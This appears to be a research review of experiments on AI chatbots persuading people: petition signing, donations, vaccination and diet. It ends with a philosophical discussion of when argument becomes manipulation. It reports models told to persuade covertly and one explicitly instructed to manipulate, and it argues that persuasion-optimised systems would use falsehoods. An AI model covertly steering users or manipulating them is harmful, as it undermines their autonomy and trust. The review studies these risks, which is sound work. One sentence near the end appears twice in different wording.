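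The interviewing questions seemed to raise men's intentions to change their diet, from 66 on the researchers' combined score in the control group to about 95, but made no difference to women's. The evidence is weak because only 68 men took part, spread over four groups, and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Every group that got the questions also got the arguments, so Zaal and colleagues could not tell whether the questions would have worked alone.

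### Warm words and an expert's recommendation

Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, tested warmth and standing in the same experiment. In 2021, 196 unvaccinated Dutch-speaking adults in Belgium asked a chatbot questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and it chose its answers from a fixed set. For about half the participants, many answers included phrases like "I understand your concern" or a reminder that the decision was theirs. Before the conversation, participants read a recommendation of the chatbot from either a well-known vaccinologist or a group of ordinary Flemish people with questions about vaccines.

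Neither the warm phrases nor the expert's recommendation made people feel freer and better understood, or made them more willing to use the chatbot again. Willingness averaged 3.15 on a five-point scale with the phrases and 3.45 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The phrases backfired when the chatbot kept replying that it did not understand. Once such replies made up more than about 4% of the conversation, people who got the warm phrases felt less free and less understood than people who did not. Presumably, "I understand your concern" is more irritating when it comes from a program that then can't understand the question. The resulting effect on willingness to get vaccinated was small and only marginally significant. The finding also rests on few people, since 152 of the 196 never saw such a reply.

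This chatbot was poorly suited to testing empathy, because on average only 53% of its answers were correct. Large language models rarely have to reply that they don't understand a question, so the warning may no longer apply to them. Still, a program can express sympathy without effort, and people may discount it unless the answers are good.

The expert's recommendation was also a weak test of standing, since it was only a brief note before the conversation. But the result agrees with the experiment that PsyPost describes, in which debunking conversations worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In both experiments, people could judge the answers for themselves. Standing might matter more when they can't, as when a patient has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

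### Stories and empathy in the contest with AI

The human persuaders in the 2026 contest communicated by text and could use stories, questions and charm as well as argument. In 71% of their conversations on political issues, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. The AI beat the human persuaders by 6.0 points.

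However, the persuaders chose and reported their own approaches. If they turned to stories when a conversation was going badly, stories would look less effective than they are. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the randomised canvassing experiments, even though it comes from many conversations.

Humans didn't have an advantage in warmth either. In the charity study, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They also gave it higher ratings on all 14 questions about techniques for encouraging donations, including emotional appeals and small commitments that lead to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these uniform ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

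The slowed version of the AI gives a better clue about warmth. Short, slow messages made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, but they also made people feel less understood and made the AI less persuasive. People may have felt better understood by the long replies because these addressed more of what they had said.

A confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead either. In the earlier quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over humans was partly linked to "maximizers", words such as "completely". In the 2026 contest, the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans, though it also used fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Its lead did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for these differences.

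The difference in subject may explain why stories helped on the doorstep but not in the chat. Stories can build sympathy, and prejudice against a group is partly a lack of it, whereas a conspiracy theory contains claims that facts can refute. In *Just the Facts*, an AI lost most of its effect on conspiracy beliefs when it had to rely on stories and feelings.

Alternatively, the doorstep arguments may have been too few. A canvasser who talks for five minutes can't make nearly as many checkable claims as an AI does in a typical conversation. Stories may persuade people better than a few arguments do, but less well than many. To find out, researchers would have to test stories and arguments on the same topic and follow up with people months later.

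### Friends, voices and other gaps

The 2026 contest's greatest weakness as a test of human persuasion is that the persuaders were strangers to their audience. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, including by text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on people texting friends to get them to vote, and note that a relationship can make such messages unusually effective. They concede that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience knows and trusts. They also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

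Voice and presence are less likely to be what the humans lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, though a recorded video is a poor substitute for someone across the table waiting for an answer. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments on transgender people, canvassing had an overall effect of 0.08 standard deviations at the door and 0.04 by telephone. This difference may not be due to being there in person, because the telephone calls were shorter (6.6 minutes on average) and reached different voters.

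Of the means in the table, stories have the best evidence of adding to the effect of argument, and most of that evidence concerns prejudice. Sympathetic listening, warm phrases and an expert's recommendation added no clear persuasive effect in the experiments that varied them, though only the listening experiment was large. None of these experiments isolated favours, the example of others, practical help or friendship, so it is still an assumption in this setting that lacking them makes an argument-only system less persuasive. Of these four, friendship seems the most likely to matter.

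### Chatbots that are no longer strangers

AI products are gaining some of what the experiments left out. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can speak aloud and remember earlier conversations, and companion apps offer characters that play a friend or partner for months.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) treats features like memory and interpersonal manner as dials that developers can turn. In this theory, a chatbot's replies are testimony about the world, and the dials affect how much precision a user assigns to them. Precision here means how reliable a piece of evidence seems, and therefore how much it counts. A standard way to write this kind of belief updating is:

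new belief = (P × prior belief + T × testimony) / (P + T)

P is the weight people give to what they already think, and T is the weight they give to the testimony. Suppose someone rates a claim at 40 out of 100 and a chatbot's testimony points to 80. If P is 3 and T is 1, the new rating is (3 × 40 + 1 × 80) / 4 = 50. If months of friendly conversation doubled T, the same arguments would raise the rating to (3 × 40 + 2 × 80) / 5 = 56.

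Morrin and colleagues place these shifts in belief on a spectrum. The most extreme cases, which clinicians have begun to describe, involve people whose delusions seem closely tied to long dialogues with a chatbot. Milder cases involve users whose convictions change gradually without any illness. They suggest that carefully configured chatbots could support people's wellbeing in some clinical settings, but that the same configuration could also be used for radicalisation or for political clones of real people.

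The theory is plausible, but it depends on warmth, memory and acquaintance raising T, and the experiments give only limited support for that. Personal information about the user added very little in the 2025 tests, so a chatbot that remembers your job and your party may not gain much from tailoring its arguments to them. Sympathetic listening and warm phrases improved impressions at best. But these were mostly single conversations of a few minutes with a stranger, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a year of daily contact.

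Long acquaintance could also work against a chatbot, because the user will have seen it make mistakes, as people usually have with old friends. Claude's influence on quiz takers declined with repetition, and He notes that in other research the benefits of chatbots have tended to shrink over time.

Warmth may matter mainly because it keeps people talking. The smokers preferred the interviewing chatbot even though it didn't motivate them more, and a user who enjoys a conversation is more likely to start another. If each conversation moves opinion a little, a companion chatbot that talks to someone every day has far more opportunities to persuade than a canvasser who calls once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase an effect. To test the role of acquaintance directly, researchers could present the same arguments through a chatbot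 that people have used for months and through one that is new to them.

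## Does argument change what people do?

Argument changes what people do, at least when the act is small. After a few minutes of conversation with a language model, more people signed real petitions and people gave more money to charity. Conversation alone hasn't clearly increased vaccination, which requires more of people, but some chatbots that also helped people book or plan a vaccination have increased it.

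### Between intending and doing

Health psychologists studied this question long before there were chatbots to test. People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a review of 422 studies in which the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53. That doesn't show that strengthening an intention would change behaviour, because someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and go running, whatever anyone says to them.

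Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore reviewed only experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. Their *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), the review that Ajzen and colleagues cite, covers 47 experiments and reports average effects of 0.66 standard deviations on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

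So behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. That ratio can't be assumed to hold generally, because some of the treatments may have changed behaviour by another route, such as teaching a skill, and McDermott (2016) notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau gave a contrasting result. Prestwich (2015) concludes only that intentions do influence behaviour, but less than the correlations had suggested.

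The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Some forget. In one experiment Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. Others put the act off, miss the moment, or never take a necessary first step such as making an appointment. People carry out easy intentions more often than hard ones, and intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour.

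Hardly any of these failures comes from a lack of reasons. A parent who forgot to ring the clinic doesn't need to hear again why vaccines work. This suggests that a system limited to argument will do best when people can act as soon as the conversation ends, before they can forget.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that favourable case in their petition experiments, which involved 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both studies. Each person was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of pigs on farms and the right of asylum seekers to work. They then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. The control group chatted about a topic such as recycling. In the other groups, the model was instructed to persuade the person to sign without revealing this aim.

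To sign the petition afterwards, people had to give a name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive campaign updates. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. These effects are comparable to, and often larger than, those in other petition experiments the researchers reviewed, some of which used face-to-face canvassing.

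The second study used newer models, some new petitions and different prompts, so it is hard to say what made the effect larger. But better prompts can't explain the whole increase. One prompt, which told the model to give facts about the issue, appeared in both studies, and its effect grew from about 12 points to 16.2.

The change in behaviour was surprisingly large compared with the change in attitudes. In the second study, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point rise in signing is at least 19.7 / 50 = 0.39 standard deviations. Behaviour therefore changed more than twice as much as attitudes, whereas in Webb and Sheeran's experiments it changed less than people's stated intentions. This may be partly because people who already strongly support a cause have little room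 to support it more, but can still sign.

Other behaviour changed less. In the first study, people who had talked to a persuasive model gave the campaign group 8p more of their bonus, or 4.9 percentage points. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a dull task that raised 3p per click, but this result depended heavily on a single petition, about child poverty. At the end, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with the campaign group instead of switching it to another charity.

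The participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so a campaign could not expect the same results from everyone it contacted. Some may also have signed to please the researchers. Signing meant giving an email address, which is a bigger favor than a friendly answer on a rating scale, but still a small one.

### Eight ways to get a signature

The second study compared eight strategies, and about 1,000 people talked to a model under each. The examples in the table are invented and refer to a petition to protect trees.

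| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Invented example | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined ("Mega") | Use any mix of the other seven, or none | – | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Form a definite plan for when, where and how to act | "When we finish, open the page and type in your email address." | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | "You think old woods matter. Would you put your name to that?" | 20.6 |
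| Emotional activation | Arouse sympathy or outrage | "Picture a 400-year-old oak felled in a morning." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who follows through." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine having done nothing | "How would you feel if your local wood went next?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
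| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | "Councils have dropped felling plans after petitions this size." | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | "Ancient woodland covers only a small part of the country." | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, but it was still about two-thirds of the effect of the full range of techniques. Argument alone appears to have moved people to act, with everything else combined adding at most 7.5 points.

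It is less certain that the arguments caused the 16.2-point rise in signing. Every persuasive model tried to get people to sign, whatever its strategy, so the group that heard facts about the issue was also steered towards signing. No group talked to a model that only described the petition and asked people to sign it. If that request alone would have raised signing by 10 points, the facts added only about 6.

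The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two strategies can reach 4.4 points. The combined strategy is clearly better than facts about the issue, but the order of the strategies in between could easily change in another experiment.

The boundary between argument and "other techniques" is blurry. Information on impact is an argument, since it gives evidence for a claim, and "you would regret doing nothing" is a reason to act. The weakest strategy may differ from the others in its conclusion. Facts about disappearing woodland support the claim that woods need protecting, but they don't show that a signature would protect them or that this person should sign today. A persuader who wants someone to act probably needs arguments for acting, and those may not be the arguments that best change the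 person's view of the issue.

### Changed minds and new signatures

Consistent with this, the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The first study tested five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, giving 15 conditions. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18.

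These correlations come from too few data points to show that the true correlation is zero. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 from 15 points, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 from eight points. Noise makes any real correlation even harder to detect. Each condition in the first study had roughly 430 people, so the share who signed was uncertain by up to 5 percentage points either way. In the second study, the effects on signing were all within 7.5 percentage points of each other, so there was little real variation to correlate with attitudes.

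A very strong link would probably have shown up anyway. Across the same 15 conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing. In the second study, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16. Comparing prompts in the first study shows a similar pattern. Facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the effects on signing were 12 and 13 points. Information helps to change people's opinions, but the extra change doesn't seem to lead to more signatures.

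These results don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Suppose one prompt changes the minds of 10 people in 100 and another changes the minds of 20, and each produces 20 extra signatures. The more persuasive prompt didn't produce more signatures, but everyone whose mind changed under either prompt could still have signed. The condition averages would be the same if the signers had all been people whose minds didn't change.

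An experiment that ranks models or prompts by how far they shift opinion may give the wrong ranking for a campaign that wants people to act. For example, the AI's lead over champion debaters was in changing people's ratings, and it may not extend to changing what they do.

### Moving people who already agree

Some evidence suggests that the people whose attitudes change are mostly not the people who act. Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by their views before the conversation, counting those who scored above 5 on a seven-point scale as supporters. Attitudes changed mainly among people who weren't yet supporters, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who were.

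Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation, as opposed to persuasion. It would explain why facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. Someone who already thinks the country should protect its trees has little need for another reason, and may only need to learn that a petition exists, that signing takes a minute and that it might help.

These supporters resemble Sheeran and Webb's inclined abstainers, who form an intention but fail to carry it out. Many of the supporters, however, probably had only a favourable opinion they had never acted on, because someone who had never heard of the petition could not have intended to sign it.

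The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main results. Supporters also had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked for this and concluded it did not explain the pattern.

If the pattern holds, a persuader could affect politics without changing anybody's opinion. Suppose two sides of an issue have 1,000 sympathisers each, and 100 on each side would normally write to their MP. If a chatbot got another 15% of one side to write, the MP would receive 250 letters from that side and 100 from the other, but opinion surveys taken before and after would show no change.

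### Giving away a pound

The last study in the 2026 contest between AI and human experts measured a different act, donating to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or a model that discussed something non-political. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

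Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or 6.6p per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 points. The AI led by 14.7 points because the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more on average.

Claude's instructions were to use information on impact, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This counts as argument by the field's definition, and Claude beat human canvassers who could use any approach they liked. But in participants' ratings of persuasion techniques, Claude's largest leads over the canvassers were for helping participants make a definite plan to give (15.0 points out of 100) and for small commitments (12.6), ahead of information on impact (10.3). If those ratings can be trusted, Claude also used techniques it wasn't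 told to use.

Persuasion seems to change an act much more when the persuader asks for that act. In the first petition study, where the models tried to get people to sign, the share of the bonus that people donated rose by only 4.9 percentage points. That is less than a quarter of the effect in the charity study, where the model asked for money. The two studies differed in their models, causes and bonuses, so the comparison is rough.

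About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect, and the AI's lead had fallen to 1.4 points (margin of error −2.2 to 5.0). The control group had started with only 341 people, so the researchers could have missed a lasting effect of a few pence.

This matters less to a charity than a faded opinion would to a campaigner, because the charity keeps the first donation whether or not the donor would give again. But regular giving is worth far more to a charity than a single pound, and there was no sign in the follow-up that one conversation creates regular givers.

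### A chatbot against a leaflet

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested whether a short chatbot conversation could get parents to vaccinate their children against HPV (human papillomavirus), a common sexually transmitted virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. Parents have to arrange an appointment and take the child to it, and they have days or weeks in between to change their minds.

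The 1,297 parents lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and had a child of eligible age who was unvaccinated or might be. On average they put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. One group read nothing. Another read official health leaflets of about 600 words for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It used its usual style with one group and kept to three sentences per message with the other.

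| Compared with reading nothing | Leaflets | Usual chatbot | Brief chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention straight afterwards (points out of 100) | +13.5 | +12.1 | +8.4 |
| Intention after 15 days | +6.1 | +3.3 (not significant) | +3.8 |
| Intention after 45 days | +5.9 | +3.7 (not significant) | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Odds of vaccination within 45 days (margin of error) | × 1.57 (0.82 to 3.03) | × 1.72 (0.89 to 3.31) | × 1.14 (0.56 to 2.29) |

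The leaflets did at least as well as the chatbots, even though they could not respond to individual parents' worries. The brief chatbot was significantly less persuasive than the leaflets straight after the session. It gave parents the least to read, about 370 words compared with about 820 from the usual chatbot. This fits the pattern in political persuasion, where models that produce more text tend to persuade more.

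Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the leaflets' effect on intention lasted longer, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Although the leaflets' effect was significant after 45 days and the chatbots' effects were not, the differences between them were only 2 or 3 points, well within the margin of error. In addition, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups began the session without finishing it, compared with 20 in the other two groups.

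No group was significantly more likely than the parents who read nothing to vaccinate their children or donate to an immunisation charity. The trial could not have detected a moderate effect, although results like these are often summarised as a failure to change behaviour. Only 82 parents across all four groups reported a vaccination by day 45. If 7 in 100 parents would have vaccinated anyway, the estimate for the usual chatbot implies that 11 in 100 did so after the conversation, with a margin of error from 6 to 20.

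The usual chatbot's effect on intention after 45 days was 0.11 standard deviations. Webb and Sheeran's ratio suggests that the effect on behavior would be slightly more than half of that, or 0.06 standard deviations. For an act that about 9% of people perform, that is less than 2 percentage points. A study would need many thousands of parents to detect an effect that small.

### Chatbots inside a health service

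Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with trials in mainland China and Hong Kong whose chatbots were part of a larger service. The table also includes an earlier trial of COVID-19 vaccine chatbots, *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023).

| Trial | What people got | Comparison | Share who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, 2,671 parents | Two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot with booking information, and regular reminders to use it | Usual local promotion | 7.1% against 1.8% vaccinated or booked |
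| Pneumococcal vaccine, 374 older people | Monthly sessions suited to how ready they were, with nearby clinics and a question about when and where they would go | A chatbot that sent a standard video | 29.4% against 18.7% vaccinated |
| HIV self-testing, 531 men | Free test kits and guidance from a chatbot | Free test kits and guidance from trained staff | 81.2% against 85.7% tested |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 748 relatives of children and older people | About a week's access to a chatbot | No chatbot | No significant difference in any of five groups |

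The HPV trial is the most useful comparison because it also used a large language model. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, worked with 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, where families paid for the vaccine themselves. Parents in half the classes got the chatbot. Most of the increase was in appointments, which parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. The preferred vaccine was scarce, with waits of six months or more, so appointments were a reasonable measure for a two-week trial.

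Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate their daughters hardly changed. The share who were willing fell from 74% to 71% in the chatbot group and from 72% to 68% in the other, and these changes did not differ significantly. Uptake still rose, which looks like mobilisation again, since about three-quarters of the parents were willing before they saw the chatbot. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' study were much further from being willing at the start, with an average of 27 out of 100.

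Longer arguments can't explain the difference, because the median session with Hou and colleagues' chatbot lasted 2.9 minutes. But parents could return to it, and coordinators sent them the link every four days, which may also have reminded them about the vaccine. The chatbot could also tell them where to go and how to book. Nearly half of these parents consulted a health professional during the trial, compared with 18% of the others, so a doctor or nurse may have done some of the persuading. The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's answers from these other influences.

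The trial of vaccination against pneumococcal disease, which includes a common form of pneumonia, comes closer to isolating the effect of practical help. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), both groups used a chatbot, could get the vaccine free, and could watch three-minute videos by the same doctor. The more successful chatbot first asked whether people intended to get vaccinated. It showed a video about the risks to those who didn't, and a video about safety and side effects to those who did but had no immediate plans. People who were ready got a list of nearby hospitals with opening hours, and ticked a box to show when and where they would go. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt.

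Ticking that box is a simple implementation intention. It added little to the petition experiments, where people could sign on the spot, but it addresses forgetting and missed chances when the act is weeks away. Still, it may not have been the decisive part. Only 70 of the 187 people with the better chatbot asked it any questions, so argument, in the sense of answering objections, played a small role. In that chatbot's group, 80% completed at least one session, compared with 58% of the other group, so some of the difference could come from holding people's attention.

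The HIV trial, reported in *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a chatbot could replace the trained staff who guide men through a home test. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a testing rate up to 10 percentage points lower with the chatbot. The rate was 4.5 points lower, and the margin of error stayed just within the limit. Every man could have a free kit, and no group went without support, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded anyone to test. An earlier trial that the researchers cite suggests that the service as a whole can have a large effect, since 88% of men tested themselves when they were offered the staffed version, compared with 2% of men who only saw general promotion of HIV testing.

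Lee and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a health chatbot will work if people have enough time with it. Thai parents who used a chatbot were less likely to lose confidence that the vaccines worked, but 26% of the Hong Kong parents who used one became less willing to vaccinate, compared with 12% of those who did not. Nearly two-thirds of the original 2,045 participants dropped out, so none of these figures is very reliable.

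### What the act costs

People's behaviour may be easiest to change when they are about to make a choice anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted how many people chose a sponsored book. Picking at random among five would give 20%. Across five conditions with about 400 people each, the share ranged from 22.4%, which could be chance, to 61.1%. A person who wants a book gives up very little by taking the one a chatbot recommends, and may not strongly prefer another.

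The cost of an action doesn't fully explain whether people can be persuaded to take it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, tested a model that was explicitly told to manipulate people, so it was not limited to honest argument. Compared with a control group, the model raised the odds of signing a petition by 34% and, in an experiment about investing a bonus, the odds of an act involving real money by 52%. If 30 people in 100 would have invested anyway, a 52% increase in the odds means about 39 would invest after talking to the model. In the health experiments, the model had no clear effect on either kind of behaviour. Investing a bonus costs more than signing a petition, at least if the investment does badly, so the subject must matter as well as the cost.

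Comparing actions on the same subject is a better way to test whether persuasion depends on how demanding the action is. Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but did not affect their intention to have a colonoscopy, which is invasive and takes far more organising. Both tests look for the same disease, so the arguments for them must overlap a lot. But the study measured only what people said they would do.

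The trials that measured behaviour don't separate the effect of inconvenience from the effect of delay. People could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus on the same device within a minute or two of the last message, while getting vaccinated meant going somewhere else days later. Argument may fail to produce vaccinations because they are inconvenient, or because its effect on intentions has mostly worn off by the time anyone can act. Researchers could test these explanations by asking for a trivial act a week after the conversation, or by offering a vaccine in the next room. If delay is the main obstacle, the timing of a conversation will matter more than its quality. Voting would then suit this kind of persuasion, since a campaign knows the date and could hold the conversation that morning.

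Lasting habits, which Hunter hoped argument could change, are harder on both counts because a person has to act again and again, often against an old routine. The evidence on chatbots and habits, such as He's on smoking and Chalaguine and colleagues' on eating meat, is mostly about intentions. According to Sheeran and Webb, people are more likely to carry out their intentions if they keep track of their progress, such as in a diary. A chatbot could ask about progress every week and argue only when the user was wavering, but it would then be more like the diaries and reminders that Hunter wanted to improve on than like a debater.

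## When does arguing become manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on several of their accounts a system can manipulate people without saying anything false. Restricting a system to argument might therefore not make it safe, even though most people regard giving reasons as a fair way to change someone's mind.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and threats to end a friendship. Philosophers usually distinguish these tactics from both rational persuasion and coercion, but find it hard to say what the tactics have in common. Noggle sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

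Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow. The usual example is a subliminal advert that makes people want a drink without their noticing the message, though real subliminal adverts probably don't work nearly so well. If manipulation were always like this, a system that only argues could hardly ever manipulate anyone, because people have to read and understand a reason before it can affect them. Guilt trips and nagging would not count either, since their targets can still think. But widening the definition to cover every influence that isn't rational makes it too broad. It would then include a graphic picture of the damage from smoking, which may tell people nothing new but doesn't seem manipulative.

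Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more promising version, on which manipulation is influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A user can see a chatbot's arguments, but not the arguments it held back or the profile it used to choose between them. Other philosophers think that manipulators hide their intentions, a view that would cover a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser. Both versions have trouble explaining how open tactics can be manipulative, as when a teenager nags for a new phone and the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing.

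On the trickery account, manipulation leads people into some kind of mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Someone who reads ten true sentences about a rare side effect and one about a common benefit may believe nothing false and still give the side effect too much weight. An argument-only system can therefore trick people by emphasis alone. This account has trouble explaining why nagging and emotional blackmail count as manipulation, since neither need mislead anyone.

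The pressure account fits those tactics better. On this account, manipulation makes refusal unpleasant without going as far as coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. A chatbot has few ways to do this, because a stranger loses nothing by displeasing it. It can still describe how other people will disapprove, and it can repeat itself indefinitely. Repetition alone may not be manipulative, however. Noggle judges that someone who keeps offering rational arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome is being excessive but not manipulative.

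Few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure, so some define it as either trickery or pressure. Noggle's theory tries to unite the two by treating giving in to pressure as a mistake too, because the person acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and thinks that influences are manipulative by degrees, with no sharp boundary.

### Why argument seems respectful

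Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation as many people would. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. If a chatbot tells a smoker that she spends £4,000 a year on cigarettes, for example, she can check the figure against her own spending and reject it if it is wrong.

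Some philosophers think that giving people reasons does more than protect them from error. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats offering people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard view in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity for reason.

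The argument has merit, but it depends on the listener being able to check the reasons they are given and find out about any left out. It also doesn't account for why the persuader chose those reasons, which some critics think is what matters.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of Gorin's cases, a person plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice, true information and sound arguments. Then they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. You had good reasons for everything you came to believe, but if you later read about the plan in their diary, you could fairly conclude that they had been manipulating you.

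In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but most of her voters oppose her plans for it. She bases the rest of her platform on opinion polls, argues well for it, wins, and then pushes through her climate policies. Gorin says we can suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. In that case, the voters had good reasons to vote for her and acted on those reasons, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

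Gorin's explanation builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators treat reasons as levers and will use a bad reason if it works. Gorin adds that they will also use a good reason if it works better, but it is then a coincidence that the reason is good.

A critic could reply that the secret plan in both cases, not the arguments, makes them manipulative. This seems right about the candidate, whose voters lacked a fact they would have cared about. But the reply does little to clear a chatbot's owner of manipulation, because users rarely know what the owner wants from them.

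 But the reply gives a chatbot's owner little comfort, because users rarely know what the owner wants from them.

Gorin's manipulator closely resembles the persuader in Hunter's theory, where persuasion has no built-in rules and even untrue arguments count if they work. A system that chooses arguments only by how well they persuade will use a false one whenever it has one that works better than the true ones, unless something stops it.

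The reward formula in the university-fees system, for example, had no term for truth. People wrote that system's arguments and could keep false ones out. But a language model writes its own arguments, and its developers can train it or filter its output for persuasiveness using a similar formula.

Such a system may never intend to deceive anyone, which is a problem for definitions that require a manipulator to have bad intentions. Michael Klenk instead argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A developer who rewards a chatbot for changing minds, and never checks how it does so, would fit that description without wanting any user to believe something false.

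### When good reasons are unwelcome

Tsai (2014) raises a different worry in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, which applies even to honest persuaders who mean well. Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good. Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, though philosophers often assume it can't. It is paternalistic if the persuader doubts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons, conveys that doubt, and intrudes on a decision that belongs to the other person. For example, a woman who has smoked for 30 years knows that smoking causes cancer. A colleague who explains this to her every lunchtime is telling the truth, but is also treating her as if she couldn't have thought of it herself.

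*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be wrong, but holds that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. On this view, a chatbot can avoid most of the problem by stopping when the user asks. If the wrong lies in distrust instead, a chatbot that explains the obvious may be insulting from its first message.

An argument can be paternalistic or manipulative without being both. A smoker who opens a stop-smoking app has invited its arguments, so Tsai's paternalism objection is weak there. It is stronger against a general-purpose chatbot that brings up her smoking when she asks for a recipe.

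### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

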